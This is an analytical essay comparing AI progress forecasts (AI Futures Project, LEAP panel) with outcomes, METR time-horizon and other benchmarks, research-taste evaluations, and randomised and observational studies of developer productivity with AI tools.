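When a model gives an observation a probability below 4%, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but could not firmly identify it. The observation is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3x and 3x. If the acceleration were 1.3x and AI caused 80% of it, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2x, the same figure Lifland and colleagues used for May 2026 in one of their calculations. At the low end of METR's range, then, AI's contribution would not have grown since the spring.

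The group's grading of its own scenario is another reason for caution. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, the estimate had risen to 70–90%. One of the measures that lagged in February was uplift, or how much AI speeds up progress, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025. In November, they put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly during 2026, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

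### A panel that moves more slowly

People who often publish forecasts about AI are not typical of people who study it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began surveying a broader group in June 2025 and will run for three years. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

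The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups' answers to many questions and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists on the panel were not systematically more sceptical than people from the industry.

In 2025, experts on average gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends implied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of overall unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years.

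The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in April and May 2026 with their own answers from nine months before. The question, one of the Institute's first, was about the impact AI will have had by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the panellists moved by no more than one level, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

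Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so the average expert has moved to roughly the scale of impact that the diffusion-limited view expects, though 2040 is early for that view. Experts still gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. Combining the experts' median answers gives about a 20%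 chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

The Institute repeated only the question about impact, so these dates are not a revision, despite its article's title. The wording of a question can also shift such dates by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

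The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports steady expectations in an earlier round of questions, asked in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, up from 36 in 2024 and in line with official energy projections. The median expert also expected new graduates and other beginners to still make up about 7% of hires at the top technology companies. The experts' forecast for a hard programming test was out of date almost immediately.

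### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table combines some of his cases with others from LEAP and from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 23% of LEAP experts expected AI to master it by the end of 2030 | Best score of 94% by September 2026 |
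| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | LEAP's median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP's median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
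| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Most of the errors are in the same direction. Todd gives two reasons for his. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% may reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

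A single missed forecast can look worse than it is. The LiveCodeBench result was based on 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, but one forecaster pointed out that earlier models had together solved three, so the number solved by any model had risen by only two.

Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the hardest in mathematics, and each carries a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and another quarter said at most 30%. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were more doubtful, and their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several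 years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The date of the solution matters when judging a 60% forecast for 2040, even though that forecast was on the right side of even odds. Suppose the chance of a solution is the same each year until one appears. A 60% chance over 15 years is then about 6% a year, an 81% chance is about 10.5% and a 30% chance is about 2.4%. A solution in 2026 therefore favours the 81% forecast over the 30% forecast by more than 4 to 1, whereas knowing only that a solution came before 2040 would favour it by 2.7 to 1. Todd had given a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

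This is good evidence about how fast AI improves at tasks whose answers can be checked, but weaker evidence about research taste, where feedback comes late.

The forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. So far, they have underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but not its effect on the economy as a whole. This pattern fits both fast research with slow adoption and the order of events in *AI 2027*.

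Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Some predictions missed by more. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

In a separate survey, 413 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The participants had chosen to take part and had fairly short timelines, with a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Those who expected such AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the 2025 scores were little help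 in deciding whose long-term forecast to trust.

Older forecasts show how much a single wrong input can matter. In the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson both modelled when AI would transform the economy. Their estimates of company spending and the price of computing power were close. But a retrospective quoted in a discussion of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading found that they had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. With updated figures for spending and algorithms, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

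### Why the panel and the vocal forecasters still differ

The AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027 and LEAP's experts expect AGI around 2050, partly because they were forecasting different things. SAR concerns only AI research, and the project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. LEAP's question covers every non-physical occupation, includes a limit on cost and depends on when most of the panel recognises that AGI has arrived. The project's forecast for TED-AI, which is more comparable to LEAP's AGI, is still about two decades earlier than LEAP's.

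Little of the disagreement comes from different expectations about the next few years. LEAP's superforecasters expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, which is not a sceptical forecast. If the horizon then doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, it would reach a working year, his requirement for AC, in less than three years. Yet the superforecasters expect AGI to take about another two decades. Either they think the trend will slow, or they think a long time horizon on software tasks leaves most of the work towards AGI still to do. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned experts similarly agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow.

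The two groups also seem to respond to different things. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in response to faulty assumptions, coding results and a single outside estimate of one company's progress. LEAP's panellists raised their expectations of AI's impact by a fraction of a level over nine months in which AI exceeded several of their benchmark forecasts, though they may have raised them for other reasons. A broad panel's average should move less than the forecasts of its most attentive members, since many panellists do not follow each new result and averaging reduces the effect of any one person's change of mind. The average is therefore slower to reflect real news, but also less affected by a single mistaken measurement.

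The panel's AGI dates come from a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result and METR's estimate for Anthropic. They are evidence of what experts believed that spring, but they don't show whether those experts would find the autumn's results as persuasive as the AI Futures Project did.

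## What do benchmarks of coding and research show?

Much of the evidence behind the forecasts that changed in early 2026 came from benchmarks, above all METR's measurements of time horizon. AI has improved very quickly on tests of coding and mathematics, and faster since 2024 than before. This favours the short-timelines view only to the extent that the same skill carries over to research, where often nobody has specified the task or how to score it.

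### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 70% on a test means little to anyone who doesn't know the questions. METR expresses ability in human working time instead. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task in a large set, most of it software work. The average time of the successful attempts is the task's length. Where nobody succeeded, METR estimates the length.
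2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records whether it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 a 64% chance on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance on tasks twice as long.

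The horizon measures how long people take to do a task, and the AI may finish much sooner. The horizon depends on which people METR timed. Someone who knows a company's code will usually fix a bug faster than a newcomer, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if METR timed the company's own staff. Kwa and colleagues warn that a horizon applies only to a given field, set of tasks and level of human skill and context.

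Task length is a reasonable stand-in for difficulty because agents tend to fail at stringing many steps together more than at any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. But difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed the 30-minute mark by 2025, so this easier stretch cannot explain their rapid progress since then.

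Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since an error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

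### The trend and its latest figures

Kwa and colleagues tested 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Growth then accelerated. By August 2025, Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's figure was about 3.6 months in November 2026. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months raises growth from about 3.3 times a year to about ten times a year.

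| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.6 surprised Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had published forecasts weeks earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her earlier forecast as a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is close to that upper figure.

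Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. AI would be able to do these between mid-2028 and mid-2030 on the long-run trend, and could do them as early as the start of 2027 on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. If horizons start at a working week and keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a month around mid-2027, which is closer to the faster extrapolation.

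### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails a fair number of longer tasks, and its set had few tasks long enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the longest took 30 hours. Todd used other benchmarks to infer a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model, but METR's tasks were too short to confirm that estimate.

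Short-term comparisons were imprecise even before that. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the measure, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was plainly better. With this much noise, the measure can still support claims about a trend over several years, but not a claim that progress sped up in one particular quarter.

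METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimated lengths as it extends its scale. Cotra had predicted that her colleagues might struggle to write enough hard software tasks to last the year.

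Other tests have become saturated faster, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate one good model from another. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, then declared the tier saturated.

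ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to two posts by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the software around the model therefore raised its score by about 30 points, more than the gap between the two companies' models on the standard setup.

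Both camps expected most benchmarks to saturate, so only the speed of saturation helps distinguish their forecasts. Training for the tests may have increased that speed. *How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 tasks drove much of the discussion of time horizons in 2025. METR had published the topic of each task, so a laboratory could have trained on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

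### Would longer tasks become easier?

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow ever faster, even without AI helping to build AI. They reason that planning and correcting errors are general skills, so a system that can work reliably for weeks should also be able to work for months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't develop this way, because a junior programmer who handles two-week tasks well can't necessarily direct a project of several years.

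The shape of METR's curves seems relevant here. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeded at half of all one-hour tasks, it would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Later analyses used a more flexible formula for the chance of getting through a task of length t:

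S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale. The risk of failure stays constant throughout a task if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is smaller. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that the agents' risk of failure probably does fall, which would make success on very long tasks more likely than a constant risk implies.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half, and neither half-life changes. It fails 28% of the tasks in the first hour. By the sixth hour, almost all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, and about 9% of them fail in that hour. The average hourly failure rate has dropped by two thirds, although the agent never became more reliable during any task. We can't tell this mixture from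 a real improvement using success rates by task length, so those rates don't show whether horizons should grow ever faster.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

One way around saturation is to link many benchmarks, so that new tests take over as old ones fill up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 of them, by Todd's count. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. In a simple version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

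score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the scores it has. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models connect them. On the resulting scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

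On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27% and a model at 150 would score 73%. A model at 170 would score 95%, and one at 190 would score 99%. The same 20-point gain in ability raises the score by 46 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 4 near the top. The index corrects for this, so progress doesn't appear to stop when scores on a benchmark approach 100%.

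A one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measurement, argues that no existing scale measures AI ability the way degrees Celsius measure temperature. If so, the shape of the ECI trend can't prove that capability is growing steadily or that it has sped up. Upward bends at the same date in several measures built in different ways are better evidence of a speedup.

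Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such bends in four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Others bent upwards gently or steeply, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. A flexible curve can always fit the past, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted them to the data up to a certain date, measured their errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

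Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, which started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

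All three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so they are not independent evidence. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

The result is also weak evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, which suggests that a new training method was the cause. A new method can raise the pace just once, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it. The pair of straight lines matches a single change of pace. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and six months is a short time in which to distinguish them. The study appeared in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the rest of that year.

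### Can AI choose good experiments?

In *AI 2027*, automated coding speeds up algorithmic progress fourfold, and research taste provides most of the remaining speedup. Coding benchmarks therefore don't measure research taste, the skill that matters most to the short-timelines view. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of it directly in *TasteVal*.

The benchmark has eight new research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test proposes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The AI under test interprets the report and proposes the next experiment. This repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. Because the AI under test never writes the experimental code, better programming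 cannot raise its score.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

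The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match a given score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a result and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A direct comparison cannot show how far a model goes beyond the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results to the expert's scale. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

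| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Computing efficiency relative to the expert | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Final score relative to the expert | 14.6 months | 14.6 months, with no significant change |

The two measures can diverge because a model may reach a given score much sooner without achieving a much higher final score. The efficiency figure matters more if a laboratory's main constraint is chips for experiments. If the constraint is finding improvements that its best people would miss, the final score is more relevant, and that has not accelerated.

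When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research taste improves as fast in a laboratory's real research as on their eight problems.

Using a fixed agent to run the experiments does not seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through the separate agent. The problems themselves leave out more of what real research involves. Someone else has already chosen the question, a score comes back within minutes, and the experiments fit on one chip. Researchers at a leading laboratory have to decide which questions are worth asking and run experiments, often many at once, on far larger clusters.

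The models also had weaknesses that their scores don't reflect. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to published research. Most tuned or combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so problems that allow 40 hours on one chip may not require them.

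AI does worse when people judge the quality of its ideas. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves.

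These results are consistent with TasteVal. An AI that receives a score every few minutes can learn which of its guesses were wrong, while a proposal has to be judged before anyone has tried it. Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect standard, because they may share mistaken preferences.

### Do clean tests overstate ability at messy work?

The main objection to all this evidence is that benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, the necessary files and an answer that a program can check. Most work lacks at least one of these. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

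Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between performance on METR's tasks and performance in companies' own work. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in their own work. Naam compared these estimates with the horizons that METR's tasks would imply for models with the same ECI scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

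That ratio is uncertain. Its benchmark figure is an extrapolation, because METR's tasks could no longer measure such models precisely. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam's critics pointed out. If more than a fifth of requests at every length fail because the data is missing or the idea was never going to work, even a very capable AI can't reach 80% success, so its 80% horizon would be near zero.

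A large gap would not by itself support the diffusion-limited view, because it implies a delay of decades only if it keeps widening. If horizons in real work are 33 times shorter but grow just as fast, they are about five doublings behind, which is a delay of about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

Naam finds a widening gap between the benchmark trend and OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. This is the strongest evidence in Naam's comparison, but it covers four months at one company, and the kind of work that staff gave to AI may have changed as the models improved.

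TasteVal, however, includes a small test in which messiness lowered performance without slowing improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four problems by withholding the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what success meant. This roughly halved the efficiency of both models they tested. Claude Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5 on the ordinary versions and about 9.5 times as efficient on the messy ones. With only four problems, neither model's drop in efficiency was statistically significant, and withholding the scoring method makes a problem only mildly messy.

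Clean tests can also understate what AI can do. Cotra notes that by early 2026, when the measured time horizon was about 12 hours, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the projects were unusually well specified. But much of AI research can be specified in the same way, for example as a request to make a training program run faster without changing its output. The objection that the tasks are unusually well specified therefore applies more to forecasts about jobs in general than to forecasts about automating coding inside a laboratory.

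### What further gains could tell the two views apart

If METR's trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach a working week in autumn 2026 and a working year in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that SAR will arrive in 2027, before the horizon would reach a working year. That forecast can be right only if the horizon grows faster than the trend, unreleased models are well ahead of public ones, or automating research does not depend on such long tasks.

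| Doubling time from now on | Horizon reaches a working year | Bearing on how soon AI automates research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Autumn 2027 | Favours the short-timelines view clearly |
| 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Favours it slightly, since sceptics about research taste also expect coding to improve |
| 7 months | Early 2030 | Counts against SAR in 2027 |

METR's time-horizon measurements may not be able to distinguish rapid research automation from slow, adoption-limited change for long, because nobody can time enough people on tasks that take a year. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows how much the horizons already depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. Another saturated test of coding or mathematics would provide even less evidence.

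Tests on which people still outperform models are more useful. Short timelines require models' research taste to improve greatly within about a year, which would surprise someone who expects taste to remain a bottleneck. Signs of such improvement would include METR's staff starting to use evaluations that an AI designed, models agreeing with experienced researchers about proposals as often as the researchers agree with one another, or models' final scores on TasteVal beginning to double every few months, as their efficiency has. If none of this has happened by the end of 2027 but coding scores have kept rising, the case that research taste is a lasting bottleneck will be considerably stronger.

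Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. If models did well on such tasks, people who expect slow change, as he does, would find that harder to dismiss than another perfect score on a programming benchmark.

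## How much faster do people work with AI?

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. Unlike benchmarks, which measure what AI does alone, uplift studies also count the time people spend explaining a task, waiting for the result and correcting it. If AI is close to automating research, uplift among its heaviest users should already be large and rising. Published estimates range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a fourfold gain in spring 2026. Much of that range comes from differences in method, since trials, counts of output and people's own estimates produce very different results.

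### Randomised trials

The first large trials tested tools that suggested code as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave the tool to a random subset of developers, who completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

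In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

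The slowdown is little evidence about current tools, because the models used are long out of date. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today. They had to compare the time they spent with the time they would have spent without AI, which nobody observes, and better models don't make that comparison easier.

METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

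| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Ten returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

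A trial can underestimate uplift if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. For example, a hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours and three of them to 2 hours, so her uplift across all ten is 1.45x. If she submits only the seven, the measured uplift is 1.11x. Recruiting more developers like her would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

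METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing from its data, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked whether developers can tell in advance where AI will help. The speedup was 12% on tasks they expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. That supports METR's explanation, but the difference is small. The withheld tasks would have to be very different from the submitted ones to bring the true average speedup to 2x.

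The refusals are weaker evidence of uplift than they look. They show that developers believed AI helped them a great deal, but the developers in the first trial also believed it was helping when it was slowing them down. Coding agents also made it hard for some developers to report how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

### From code to finished software

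Researchers can count developers' output without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted) within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

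AI may not have caused all of this. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This gave a main estimate of 1.46x for AI's effect. The estimate could be too low, because the subtraction removes any benefit that reached everyone at once. It could also be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and busy people may use it more. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave 1.14x and 1.18x, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

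The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat. This is reassuring, but less so because checking declined, and developers don't revert errors that nobody notices. The load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

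A pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The gains below are for people who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

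| Output per developer | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that remains for people at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They model each stage as a combination of code from the previous stage and human effort:

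Y = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the stage's output, x is what arrives from the previous stage, h is human effort, and a is the weight on x. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, a low value. With equal weights and unchanged human effort, doubling x (code, for example) would raise the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

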